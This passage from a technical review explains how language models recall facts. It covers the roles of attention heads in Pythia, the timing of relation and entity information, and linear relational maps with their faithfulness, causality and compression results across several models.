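Geva and colleagues measured the combined output of a whole attention layer, so their method can't show what each head contributes. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) examined individual heads in Pythia 2.8B, using about 100 prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". It used direct logit attribution, which multiplies one component's output by the unembedding to get that component's direct contribution to the score of every word. A head's output is a sum over positions, so its contribution can also be split into one part from the subject's tokens and another from the relation's tokens.

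They conclude that the model recalls facts additively, meaning that several components each raise the score of the right answer while favouring different sets of words, and the sum favours the right answer even when some components on their own do not. They compare this to deciding whether a number is divisible by 6 without any single circuit testing for that directly. One circuit adds 1 point if the number is even, another adds 1 point if it is divisible by 3, and the number passes if it scores more than 1.5 points. The number 12 scores 2 and passes, while 4 and 9 score 1 each and fail.

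For each relation, they sorted heads by where their contribution to the right answer comes from:

- **Subject heads** get more than ten times as much from the subject's tokens as from the relation's tokens. They write attributes of the subject, such as "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum.
- **Relation heads** get more than ten times as much from the relation's tokens. They raise many plausible answers, such as a whole range of countries.
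- **Mixed heads** are all the others, which get substantial contributions from both.

Much like relation heads, MLP layers at the last position raise the scores of many answers of the right type, with little preference for the correct one.

Subject heads often raise the scores of attributes that don't fit the relation in the prompt. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", some subject head still raises "basketball". This also affects the output. After "The Eiffel Tower is in the country of", the model's most likely next word was "France", followed by "Belgium" and then "Paris". "Belgium" scored high because the relation favors countries, and "Paris" scored high because a subject head raised it.

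Relation heads err in the opposite way. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the most important one favoured "games", "roles" and "genres", and ranked "football" 14th, "violin" 28th and "basketball" 31st. It seems to raise the scores of words for anything a person can play. To check whether relation heads depend indirectly on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five with their outputs from a prompt about another subject. This did not reduce performance on average for sports, but it slightly reduced the right answer's lead for countries.

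Head 15 in layer 22, a mixed head, shows how adding the contributions from the subject's and the relation's tokens can favor the correct attribute. For Michael Jordan's sport, the head's contribution from the subject's tokens is 0.40 for "basketball", 0.35 for "football" and 0.34 for "soccer". Its contribution from the relation's tokens is 1.08 for "games" and 1.03 for "basketball", so "games" would rank first on that contribution alone. Over all the tokens, "basketball" has 1.43 and "games" has 1.35.

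*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a similar arrangement is enough for a model with one attention layer and no MLP to recall facts. A relation head writes the sum of all the attributes of one type, such as every instrument, and a subject head filters out the ones that don't belong to the subject.

### How much each kind of head matters

Of the ten heads that contributed most on each prompt, Chughtai and colleagues classed 37% as subject heads, 33% as relation heads and 30% as mixed heads. Subject heads contributed 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These shares leave out several components that lower the score.

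They also removed each kind of component's direct effect on the output and measured how much the model's loss rose. Loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so a higher loss means a worse prediction. The effects differ greatly between relations:

| Relation | Subject heads removed | Relation heads removed | Mixed heads removed | MLP layers removed |
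|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| is in the country of | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

For sports, the loss starts at 0.68, or a probability of about 51%. Removing the relation heads would lower the typical probability to about 9%, while removing the subject heads would lower it only to 45%. Subject heads probably matter so little here because mixed heads carry most of the information about the athlete. Seven of the top ten heads for sports were mixed, compared with four of the top ten for countries.

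However, a component can contribute most of an answer's score without contributing to its lead over a particular alternative. Suppose that for the Colosseum, relation heads add 2 points each to "Italy" and "Spain", and a subject head adds 1 point each to "Italy" and "Rome". "Italy" gets 3 points, "Spain" 2 and "Rome" 1. Two-thirds of Italy's score comes from the relation heads, but its lead over Spain comes entirely from the subject head. Relation heads and MLP layers that treat every subject alike can establish that the answer is a country, but choosing the right country requires information about the Colosseum.

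Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that their 10:1 boundary is somewhat arbitrary, that mixed heads are a fuzzy category, and that they studied mainly one model on a small set of prompts. Their account also holds less well in a bigger model. In Pythia 6.9B, one relation head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation's tokens, such as "plays the sport of". When the researchers stopped those tokens from attending to the name, the head went back to raising the same sports for every athlete. The relation's tokens had therefore picked up information about the athlete, so heads in that model can read the attribute from them as well as from the last token of the name.

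### A set of heuristics or a shared state

On its own, the additive account looks like a loose collection of heuristics. Relation heads promote likely answers of the right type without using the subject, subject heads promote the subject's attributes regardless of the question, and the correct word scores highest because both kinds of head promote it. The small construction in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* shows that a network can recall facts this way without enrichment, since its subject head can store the pairs of subject and attribute in its weights.

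In Pythia 2.8B, though, the subject heads seem to use a common source. Chughtai and colleagues applied individual heads' copying weights to the enriched vectors at the last tokens of various names, as if each head attended only to the name. Head 9 in layer 21 gave "basketball" for Michael Jordan, "soccer" for David Beckham and "tennis" for Roger Federer, but no strong answer for Stephen Hawking. Another head gave "USA" and "Chicago" from the same vector for Jordan. Several heads therefore take different attributes from one vector, which is fan-out, and one head gives different answers for different entities, which is reading.

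Head 17 in layer 22 works more like a detector for one answer than a reader. It mainly responds to basketball players and writes "basketball", so covering every sport this way would take one detector per sport. The sport-reading head gives slightly odd answers for subjects that aren't athletes. For the Colosseum it gives "fight", and for the physicist Niels Bohr it gives "energies" and "ATP", which is both a molecule that stores energy in cells and the name of a tennis organisation.

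*Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) found similar specialisation while studying prompts in which a false statement competes with a fact the model has learned. One head's output consisted mostly of words about places and languages. Two others had an average effect close to zero across the dataset but a large effect on individual prompts. A study that averages over many kinds of fact could easily miss heads like these.

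The evidence from Pythia suggests that the subject's attributes come largely from a shared vector, but that the model selects among them quite crudely. Much of the selection happens because the relation raises one type of answer independently of the subject. Chughtai and colleagues looked for heads whose attention to the subject depends on the relation, which is the selection mechanism that Geva and colleagues proposed. They found only a handful, all of which dealt with countries.

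### When the relation and the entity reach the last position

*Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) measured when each kind of information starts to control the answer in Qwen2.5-3B, Phi-2 and two Llama 3 models. It used eight kinds of prompt, of which three ask about facts (capitals, languages and chemical symbols) and five ask for word forms or opposites, such as "The past tense of walk is".

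At every second layer, he copied the vector at the last token from one prompt into another and checked the output. If the vector from "The official language of France is" makes the model answer "French" to "The capital of France is", it has transferred the relation. If the vector from "The capital of Japan is" makes the model answer "Tokyo" to that same prompt, it has transferred the entity's answer. He counted a kind of information as active from the first tested layer where more than 40% of transfers succeeded both there and at the next tested layer.

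The relation became active 10 to 16 layers before the entity in all four models. In Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers, the relation became active at layer 10 and the entity at layer 20. The relation came first at every threshold from 20% to 50%, but the size of the gap depended on the threshold. At 50%, it shrank to 4 layers in the smallest Llama model.

Agarwal then checked whether the entity's information was missing in the early layers. In early and middle layers, copying the vector at the entity's token changed the answer in 90–100% of cases, while copying the vector at the last token changed it in about 2.4%. In late layers the pattern reversed. The information the model needs about France is therefore present at "France" early on, but it controls the last position only much later. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' attention-blocking results and measures the delay more directly.

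In one of his controls, he copied the last vector from "The official language of Japan is" into the prompt about the capital of France. In the middle layers, this usually produced "French", not "Japanese" or "Paris". At the best layer in each model, the answer combined the new relation with the original entity in 79–86% of such tests across all the kinds of prompt. The model had computed its vector for "France" after reading "The capital of", yet it could still get the language from that vector. As with the France swap in the background section, the vector might hold the language itself or only identify the country.

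The order of arrival also does not settle how the attribute is selected. If the relation directs attention to the subject, it has to arrive first. But the relation can also arrive first in the additive account, raising the scores of all languages before subject heads add "French". Agarwal's prompts all name the relation before the entity, so word order could account for some of the gap. It is unlikely to account for all of it, because Geva and colleagues found the same sequence in prompts that name the entity first.

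### Whether the relation changes which heads read the subject

Popovič and Färber (2026), in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, tested whether linear probes could identify the relation a text expressed from the outputs of individual attention heads. They used three Llama 3 models and one Qwen3 model, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and trained the probes to distinguish five relations using five examples of each. Probes that used the heads' separate outputs at the position just before the answer were right about 90% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 65% when the probes could use only what each head had taken from the subject's last token, and to about 60% when those contributions were added together across heads.

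Most of the signal about the relation therefore comes from tokens other than the subject, as the additive account would suggest. The remaining signal, from the subject's token, may arise because the heads take different things from the subject depending on the relation. But a probe could also guess the relation from the kind of subject, since only certain things have a constellation or a mother. The 60–65% figure could be too low, because the model sometimes attends to another name for the subject. In one text, the annotators had marked "World Serpent" as the subject, but the probe's strongest evidence came from "Jörmungandr", which refers to the same creature.

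When the probe had to choose among all 16 relations in the dataset, its results also varied a lot between relations. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Popovič and Färber report F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 99% for "constellation" and 40% for "part of". The probes were more precise for relations with fewer possible answers and for relations whose signal was concentrated in fewer heads. This fits the idea that some relations have a few dedicated heads while others do not, but the scores describe how the probe reaches its decision, which may differ from how the model does.

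In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) tested more directly whether the relation changes where heads attend. They studied four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on prompts like "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the answer depends on the year. The relation comes after the name, so it can't affect the vector at the name. For every layer, they recorded how the attention to the name's last token was divided among the heads, and then changed either the relation or the year.

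Changing the relation altered the division among heads far more than changing the year did. The size of a change is half the sum of the absolute differences between each head's share before and after it. For example, if two heads' shares go from 70% and 30% to 20% and 80%, the change is (0.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.5.

To test whether this sensitivity to the relation affects the answer, the researchers picked the 10% of heads whose attention to the name depended most on the relation. They then removed what these heads had copied from the name, using questions that were not used to choose the heads. As controls, they removed the contributions of heads that were more sensitive to the year, and of random heads from the same layers with matching contributions. They conclude that the relation-sensitive heads help cause the right prediction.

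Niwa and colleagues' result is better evidence for selection through attention than what Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B, but the two results are compatible. A head can attend to the name more for some relations than for others, and still copy unwanted attributes for the others. Niwa and colleagues also used bigger models, and Chughtai and colleagues had already found that their simpler account fitted the larger Pythia 6.9B less well. It is still unclear how much of the right answer's lead comes from the relation redirecting attention, and how much from the relation raising the scores of all answers of one type.

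The experiments with years also show that the entity's vector depends on the text before it. When Niwa and colleagues replaced the vector at the name's last token with the one from a prompt about another year, the score of the answer for that year rose and the score of the answer for the original year fell. The scores of answers that were correct in other years hardly changed. An average "year" vector, estimated from other subjects, reproduced at most about a quarter of this effect, so the year had changed the vector in a way specific to the person. For Ronaldo, this would mean that the vector after "In 2010" already favours Real Madrid over Juventus before the model has processed "played for".

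The year also reached the answer by a second route that bypassed the name. From the middle layers on, the last position attended directly to the year, and MLP layers near the top turned this into a preference for the right answer. The model used both routes for most questions, and their effects added up.

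## Linear maps that approximate reading an attribute

For some relations, a single matrix and an offset can replace all the computation between the vector at an entity's name and the model's answer, and usually give the same answer. That computation involves many attention heads and MLP layers, and much of it is nonlinear.

### Relations as matrices

The idea is older than transformers. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) represents each concept as a vector and each relation as a matrix. Multiplying a relation's matrix by a concept's vector should give a result close to the vector of the related concept.

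Paccanaro and Hinton's simplest example uses the digits 0 to 9 and operations such as "+3", which wrap around so that 9 + 3 gives 2. Suppose the ten digits sit evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart. The operation "+3" is then the matrix that rotates a vector by 108 degrees. It takes 4, at 144 degrees, to 252 degrees, the position of 7. They trained the vectors and matrices on 70 of the 90 possible sums instead of setting them by hand, and the result completed all 90 correctly. The method also worked on two family trees with relations such as "father" and "aunt". When they left out both facts about the aunts of a boy called Colin, the trained system still identified the right two women.

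After training on sums with the numbers 1 to 15 but no fact about 10, the model needed only one new fact (10 + 1 = 11) to place 10 correctly, and it then got every other sum involving 10 right. A new operation usually took four to six facts, because an operation is represented by a matrix, which contains more numbers than the vector for an entity. One fact was enough for 10 because arithmetic relations constrain each other tightly, whereas knowing that Miles Davis played the trumpet does not tell anyone where he was born.

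Paccanaro and Hinton trained their vectors and matrices together for this purpose. A language model is trained only to predict text, which doesn't directly encourage it to read attributes this way. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether it does so anyway.

### Deriving the map from the model

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the vector at "Davis" after one of the middle layers, and let o be the vector at the last position after the final layer, which the model turns into word scores. The layers in between compute o from s:

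o = F(s, c)

Here c is the surrounding text, which expresses the relation. F is a long chain of attention and MLP operations, but close to any one point a smooth function behaves almost like a straight line. If s₀ is the vector for one particular musician, then for vectors near s₀

F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀)

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of F. W is the Jacobian, the matrix of F's derivatives at s₀. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number in o changes as the j-th number in s changes. Multiplying out gives a matrix and an offset:

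F(s, c) ≈ Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

If F curves sharply, this holds only for vectors very close to s₀. Hernandez and colleagues hypothesize that for many relations, F is nearly linear across all the subjects the relation applies to. If so, the derivative computed for Miles Davis should also work for the tuba player Carol Jantsch.

To reduce the error from any single subject, they compute W and b for eight subjects and average them. Each prompt starts with facts about the other seven subjects as examples, which makes the model more likely to answer with an instrument. The average is a good estimate if the model's deviations from a linear map cancel out across subjects.

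Derivatives also make it possible to estimate W from few examples. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, W has almost 17 million. Eight pairs of subject and answer are too few to determine that many numbers by ordinary curve fitting, but the derivative supplies all of them because it comes from the model's own weights.

### Why the map needs a scaling factor

The map Ws + b underestimates how much the answer changes from one subject to another. Hernandez and colleagues measured this by following the straight line between two subjects' vectors and adding up the model's actual response along the way. The model's output vector changed about 2.5 times as much as W predicted for athletes' sports, and 4.2 times as much for countries' capitals. They attribute the shortfall to layer normalisation, the step in which a transformer rescales its vectors before using them. Their remedy is to multiply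 W by a constant β:

LRE(s) = βWs + b

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, explain more clearly what β does. In their version, which scales part of the offset as well, the prediction for a subject is the average over the reference subjects sᵢ of

F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)

where Jᵢ is the Jacobian at sᵢ. Only the second term depends on the subject in question. The average of the first terms, which they call the anchor, is the same for every subject. If β is 1, the anchor dominates and the map gives much the same answer whatever the subject is.

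Suppose the anchor gives "London" 5 points and "Paris" 3, and France's difference from the reference countries adds 1.5 points to "Paris". With β = 1, "Paris" gets 4.5 points, fewer than "London". With β = 2.25, it gets 3 + 2.25 × 1.5, or about 6.4, more than "London".

Hernandez and colleagues use one value of β per model, which is 2.25 for GPT-J. At that value, the map matched the model's answer 59% of the time on average across relations, compared with 43% at β = 1. With β = 0, the map gives the same answer for every subject and still matched 17% of the time, which is a useful baseline for the other two figures.

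### Faithfulness and causality

Hernandez and colleagues test each map in two ways. The first, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model rank the same token first. When GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", the map is faithful for Davis if it also ranks "trumpet" first. The test excludes facts that the model gets wrong. For factual relations, this removed about half of the dataset.

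A map could match the model's answers without capturing what the model does with s. The causality test therefore runs the map backwards. Let s′ be the vector for Cat Stevens and o′ the model's output vector for him, which gives "guitar". If the map were exact for both musicians, subtracting one equation from the other would give

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

The change in s that turns "trumpet" into "guitar" would then be W⁻¹(o′ − o) ÷ β. Hernandez and colleagues found that larger edits work better, so they leave out the division by β:

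edited s = s + W⁻¹(o′ − o)

They put the edited vector in place of Miles Davis's vector and run the rest of the model. The test succeeds if the model's top answer is now "guitar".

Inverting W directly gives poor edits. A matrix acts like a set of channels, each of which multiplies one component of the input by a strength called a singular value. Inverting the matrix means dividing by these strengths. Suppose two channels with strengths of 10 and 0.01 each have to change the output by 0.1. The first needs a change of 0.01 in s, but the second needs a change of 10, so the channel that hardly affects the answer accounts for almost all of the edit. Hernandez and colleagues therefore use a low-rank pseudoinverse, which keeps only the strongest channels. In GPT-J they kept between 17 and 243, depending on the relation.

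### A worked example with France and Japan

The causality test checks only the answer that the edit was meant to change. A small example shows how much that can leave out. Let

France = (1, 0, 1, 0)
Japan = (0, 1, 0, 1)

For simplicity, each map gives scores for two words directly, with β = 1 and no offset. The capital map uses the first two coordinates as the scores for "Paris" and "Tokyo", respectively. France gets (1, 0), so the answer is "Paris".

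To change France's capital to Tokyo, the two scores have to change by (−1, +1). Many changes to the vector would do this, and the pseudoinverse gives the smallest, which is (−1, +1, 0, 0). The edited France vector is (0, 1, 1, 0), and the capital map now gives (0, 1), or "Tokyo".

What happens to the currency depends on which coordinates the currency map reads:

| Currency map | Scores for (euro, yen) before the edit | Scores after the edit | Currency after the edit |
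|---|---|---|---|
| Reads coordinates 3 and 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | euro |
| Reads coordinates 1 and 2, like the capital map | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | yen |
| Reads 30% from coordinates 1 and 2, and 70% from 3 and 4 | (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.3) | euro |

In the first case, the vector holds the capital and the currency separately, so an edit can change one without the other. In the second, the first two coordinates identify the country, not its capital, and each map turns that identity into a different kind of answer. In the third, the edit moves the currency scores towards "yen", but checking only the top answer would show no change.

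If C is the capital map, C⁺ its pseudoinverse and M the currency map, editing the capital from o to o′ changes the currency scores by MC⁺(o′ − o). Each row of a map is a direction the map reads. If every direction M reads is perpendicular to every direction C reads, no edit to the capital changes the currency scores. Otherwise, some edits to the capital will also change them.

The shared-code construction of Ravfogel and colleagues, described in the background section, works as in the first case, with a separate block of coordinates for each relation. They also trained models whose vectors were too small for this, with only 24 to 48 entries for 4,096 subjects and 16 relations. Between 78% and 84% of these models' errors were attributes of the right subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. So when relations have to share coordinates, a reader can pick up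 the wrong attribute even if nobody has edited the vector.

The causality test would record a success in all three rows of the table, so a high score does not show that an attribute has its own coordinates. Hernandez and colleagues describe the edited vector as an approximation of s′ and use replacing s completely with s′ as the upper limit for their edits. For the relations they plotted, their edits came close to this limit at every layer. This is evidence that W points in directions the model uses, but the edit may also have moved other attributes of Miles Davis towards those of Cat Stevens.

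### What the 2023 experiments found

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, of which 26 were factual, 8 common sense (such as the colour of a fruit), 6 linguistic (such as the past tense of a verb) and 7 stereotypes (such as the gender that a model associates with an occupation). They worked mainly on GPT-J and repeated the tests on GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-13B. For each relation they averaged the results of 24 runs, each with a different random set of eight examples.

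As the background section noted, the LRE matched the model for most subjects in 48% of the relations. Hernandez and colleagues also tried other simple maps on GPT-J, and the LRE was the most faithful for every type of relation. The failures of the alternatives help to show what the LRE depends on:

- **An LRE applied to the name's original embedding**, before the early layers have enriched it, had low faithfulness. The name's wording does not carry enough information.
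- **Translation**, which adds one fixed vector to s, also did much worse. Earlier work on word vectors had found that a fixed shift could take a country to its capital. In GPT-J, the map has to transform s as well.
- **Linear regression** on the same eight examples fell short too, as one would expect with so few data.

For the relation between a company and its CEO, no method exceeded 6%, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. Changing the layer or the examples did not help. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that the model uses a more complicated, nonlinear process for such facts.

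Rewording the question had little effect on faithfulness. Four phrasings of the question about capitals gave 84–87%, and three phrasings of the question about occupations gave 41–46%. The maps also worked about as well on vectors from prompts that contained only the subject's name. This fits the account in earlier sections, in which the model fills the entity's vector in a way that doesn't depend on the question.

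Causality was usually higher than faithfulness, averaging 81% compared with 59%. For countries' currencies, the map gave the model's answer 58% of the time, but edits based on the map succeeded 98% of the time. Hernandez and colleagues take this as a sign that the linear approximation is useful even where it does not capture the whole computation. Causality is also an easier test, because an edit only has to push s far enough for the model's own nonlinear layers to produce the new answer, whereas faithfulness requires the map to produce the answer alone.

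Across relations, the two scores had a correlation of 0.84 in GPT-J and nearly the same in the other two models, so the relations with faithful maps are mostly the ones that the maps can edit. But this correlation partly reflects how Hernandez and colleagues set up the comparison. They picked β = 2.25 because it made the two scores agree best, and with β = 1 the correlation is 0.58. They also picked the layer and rank for each relation to maximise causality. When they maximised faithfulness instead, the correlation was 0.74.

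### Why faithfulness drops in late layers

Maps for an athlete's sport matched GPT-J well when they started from a vector in layers 7 to 17, but faithfulness collapsed after layer 17. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the vector at the end of a name is used both to describe the entity and to predict the next word, and that in later layers the model replaces the description with the prediction. To test this, they removed the words that express the relation, leaving prompts such as "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger Federer tennis". The model then had to predict the sport at the name's last token, and faithfulness kept improving in later layers.

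This test does not rule out another explanation. W measures how strongly o still responds to a change in s. Once attention heads have copied the sport from the name to the last position, changing the vector at the name has little effect on the answer, even if that vector still contains the sport. When the sport directly follows the name, the name's last token is also the last position, so its vector keeps influencing the answer through the final layer.

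Ravfogel and colleagues' results on large pretrained models support this second explanation. Their probes do not depend on what the model later does with the entity's vector. In three newer models, the probes did best about three-quarters of the way through the network and only slightly worse at the final layer. At least in those models, attributes seem to remain in the vector after the model has finished reading them.

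In GPT-J, causality fell at an earlier layer than faithfulness. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that an edit at a deep layer comes too late because other positions have already read earlier versions of the vector. Hochman and colleagues later found this kind of leak in Llama and Qwen3.

### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues adapted the logit lens into what they call an attribute lens. They apply the LRE for one relation to the vector before the unembedding, so that the result is the most likely answer to one particular question. For the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", a lens for sports and a lens for universities each found a high-scoring answer in the same set of vectors. (Bradley was a US senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton.)

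They used the lens to look for facts that a model does not state. They wrote prompts to lead GPT-J to answer falsely about facts it otherwise gets right. One version stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital city of England is Oslo, and then started the same sentence a third time. The other stated the falsehood once and added an instruction to repeat it exactly. There were 11,891 prompts of each kind.

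| | True answer ranked first | True answer in the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own output, repeated falsehood | 2% | 41% |
| Attribute lens, repeated falsehood | 54% | 71% |
| Model's own output, instruction to repeat | 3% | 25% |
| Attribute lens, instruction to repeat | 63% | 78% |

They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, which comes after the false statement. The vector for "England" at that position usually still led to "London", even though the model was about to write "Oslo". In these prompts, the false statement seems to have affected the model's output much more than its representation of the country.

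Hernandez and colleagues fitted each map on ordinary prompts, so the lens shows roughly how the model would answer from this vector if nothing else interfered. It does not show that the model represents "Oslo" as false. The lens also failed to rank the true answer first in 37–46% of cases, though GPT-J gives all of these facts correctly without the bait. A wrong reading from the lens is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a fact.

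### Newer models and stricter scoring

GPT-J dates from 2021, and the results above date from 2023. In October 2026, Rohweder and colleagues reran the faithfulness test on OLMo-3-7B, a more recent open model, with the 28 relations in the dataset whose subjects are named entities. Some relations became much more linear, while others stayed near zero:

| Relation | Faithfulness, GPT-J | Causality, GPT-J | Faithfulness, OLMo-3-7B |
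|---|---|---|---|
| country's capital | 88% | 99% | 87.5% |
| athlete's sport | 76% | 94% | 95% |
| musician's instrument | 59% | 76% | 89% |
| country's currency | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| landmark's country | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| person's father | 7% | 28% | 7.5% |
| company's CEO | 6% | 31% | 5% |

The next section discusses why relations differ so much. Rohweder and colleagues could predict much of the difference from the subjects' vectors, without using the relation.

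The high scores in the last column are probably somewhat inflated, because Rohweder and colleagues picked the layer and β for each relation using the same subjects on which they then scored the map. The dataset also has only 24 countries with capitals. Eight served as examples in the prompt and eight as references for the map, which left eight to test, so 87.5% is seven right out of eight.

In a separate experiment, they used 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. OLMo-3-7B answered correctly for all of them, but the map for capitals gave the right answer for only 12. The map did worse on countries that appear less often in text. For Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam it repeated the country's name, and for Morocco and Ivory Coast it answered "Paris". They used one fixed layer and one value of β, which may have reduced the map's accuracy. Still, when it answered "Paris" for Morocco,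 the map had evidently captured something about the country, but not its capital.

Scoring only the first token causes further errors. Of the 69 universities in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, 29 have names that begin with "University", so a map can score well by producing that word for everyone. In Rohweder and colleagues' first run, maps for presidents' birth years and election years reached 100% because the model and the map were both predicting the blank space before the number. After they moved the space into the prompt, the scores were 74% and 79%. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) also warns that faithfulness can be too high when the model and the map both keep producing the same default token for a relation. But its measure of how well a linear map fits the internal vectors had correlations of 0.86 to 0.90 with faithfulness in Gemma, Llama, Mistral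 and Qwen models.

How researchers find the map also matters. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026) regard the Jacobian as a crude approximation and train a linear probe instead. They give the model a sentence and a question with a few allowed answers, such as whether the sentence is in the past, present or future tense. The probe receives the vector for the sentence but not the question, and learns to reproduce the probabilities the model assigns to those answers.

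They measured the remaining error as a KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. For tense, the error was about 0.02 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.23 in the smaller Gemma 2 2B. The fit also depended on the layer. Rephrasing the question affected some relations more than others, unlike in Hernandez and colleagues' test. Valer and colleagues report that their probe finds linear structure that the Jacobian method misses.

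A trained probe can show that some linear map takes the vector to the model's answer. The LRE is computed from the model's own derivatives, so its success is also evidence that the model's computation is close to linear. If a trained probe works where the LRE fails, the vector may encode the attribute linearly while the model reads it nonlinearly.

### Word forms

The relations closest to linear concern words rather than entities. In Hernandez and colleagues' GPT-J results, the map for comparatives (such as "big" to "bigger") reached 98% faithfulness and the one for past tenses 95%. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) extended this to forty kinds of word pair, including plurals, derived words, synonyms and the colours of things.

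Removing parts of the map tests which ones matter. The simplest version drops β and the offset and keeps only Ws, as Paccanaro and Hinton originally proposed. In GPT-J, W alone reached 90% faithfulness on 14 relations between word forms, compared with 95% for the full map. On the other relations, W alone reached 40% and the full map 61%.

The offset's contribution thus depends on the relation. Xia and Kalita compared plurals with the colours of things in Llama-7b, using several languages:

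| | W alone | Full map |
|---|---|---|
| plural (German, French, Hungarian, Portuguese) | 56% | 68% |
| colour of a thing | 19% | 70% |

For colours, adding a fixed vector to s without using W reached 45%. There are few common colours, so a fixed shift towards colour words can probably get many answers right with little information about the thing being described. A plural depends on the particular word, so no fixed shift can supply it.

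For derived words, the first token of the answer could be only the stem, which the map could get right by copying the subject. In the GPT-J examples that Xia and Kalita checked, the map consistently ranked the full form above the stem. They did not test causality, so their results do not show whether someone could also use W to edit a word's form.

*Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara, 2026) found a similar divide with a different method. It tested GloVe, an older set of word vectors, and RoBERTa and ModernBERT, two transformers trained to fill in missing words. Relations between a word and its inflected or derived forms were almost perfectly linear in all three. Encyclopedic and semantic relations had much larger errors, especially where one subject has several correct answers or several subjects share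 an answer. The divide therefore does not depend on training a model to predict the next word, or on the Jacobian method.

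## What the linear maps read, and why they fail for some relations

Hernandez and colleagues fitted a separate map for each relation, but some of these maps may read the same information. The map from a city to its country and the map from a landmark to its country both extract a country from the subject's vector, so one map might work for both.

### Using one relation's map on another's subjects

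Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025), in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, tested this by applying every map to the subjects of every other relation. Their table has one row per map and one column per relation, and each entry is the share of that relation's subjects for which the map gives the right answer. (They call this faithfulness too, although they compare the map's answer with the correct one, not the model's.) If every map read only its own relation, the table would be close to zero everywhere except on the diagonal.

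For GPT-J and the 47 relations of Hernandez and colleagues, most of the table follows this pattern, but some maps also work on other relations, in several cases scoring above 0.7. Three relations concern the gender that a model associates with an occupation, a university degree or a personal characteristic. Each of their three maps scored about 0.65 on all three relations, and the occupation map did better on characteristics than the map fitted for characteristics. The maps for a fruit's inside and outside colours were also interchangeable, though neither scored more than about 0.3.

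Christ and colleagues then built a set of 79 relations, many of which they expected to overlap. Maps were interchangeable within groups, such as those for countries and antonyms, but scored about zero on relations from other groups. In one group, the answer is already in the subject's name, as with the mathematician a theorem is named after, so the map only has to copy it. The researchers did not always predict the groups correctly. The gender relations split into one group for roles and another for people's names, and the age relations had nothing in common. The groups also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-NeoX-20B.

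Each linear map seems to extract a broad property, such as a country or a gender, rather than one specific relation. This makes no difference for a landmark, which usually has only one country. But a person can be born in one country and live in another, and a map that reads only "country" would give the same answer for both.

### Compressing 47 maps into one small network

A matrix for GPT-J has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, so the 47 matrices hold about 788 million numbers. If the maps have much in common, far fewer should be enough. Christ and colleagues trained a single network to produce all of them. It shrinks the subject's vector to *a* numbers and a vector for the relation to *b* numbers, combines them in a core table, and expands the resulting *c* numbers into an output vector. Its size is

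parameters = 4,096 × (a + b + c) + a × b × c

For example, with a = c = 100 and b = 8, the total is 851,968 + 80,000, or about 932,000. Eight numbers then describe each relation, and its map is a mixture of eight shared 100 × 100 tables.

Networks with fewer than a million parameters were more accurate than the 47 separate maps, which averaged 0.41. The comparison favours the networks, because Christ and colleagues trained them on the correct answers but computed each separate map from only eight examples. The dataset also has only about 11,000 facts, so a network of this size could memorise many of them. On subjects the network had not seen, the compressed maps for the 79 relations averaged 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving a relation's most common answer.

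Overlap in meaning explains only part of the compression. Few of the original 47 relations have interchangeable maps, yet the shared network did better than individually trained low-rank maps, the usual way to shrink a matrix. Christ and colleagues do not identify what else the maps share. When they replaced the subject and object vectors with random ones, small networks could not fit even their training facts. This suggests that the maps can be this small only because the vectors already hold most of the information.

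The compressed network also takes a relation's vector as input, so it can produce a map for a relation it never trained on. On 20 such relations, its maps beat always guessing the most common answer in 15 cases and beat a map computed from the model's derivatives in 12. Except in arithmetic, it succeeded only when the new relation was so close in meaning to a training relation that their maps were already interchangeable. In a set of 50 arithmetic operations such as "plus 6" and "minus 13", its maps for the operations it hadn't trained on were right 96% of the time.

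### What the matrix and the offset contribute

Cross-evaluation rarely compares two relations with the same subjects but different answers, where a broad property would be least useful. Rohweder and colleagues made that comparison in OLMo-3-7B. They used the 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, and 24 athletes, asking for each athlete's sport and position. They kept the offset for one question and took the matrix from the other.

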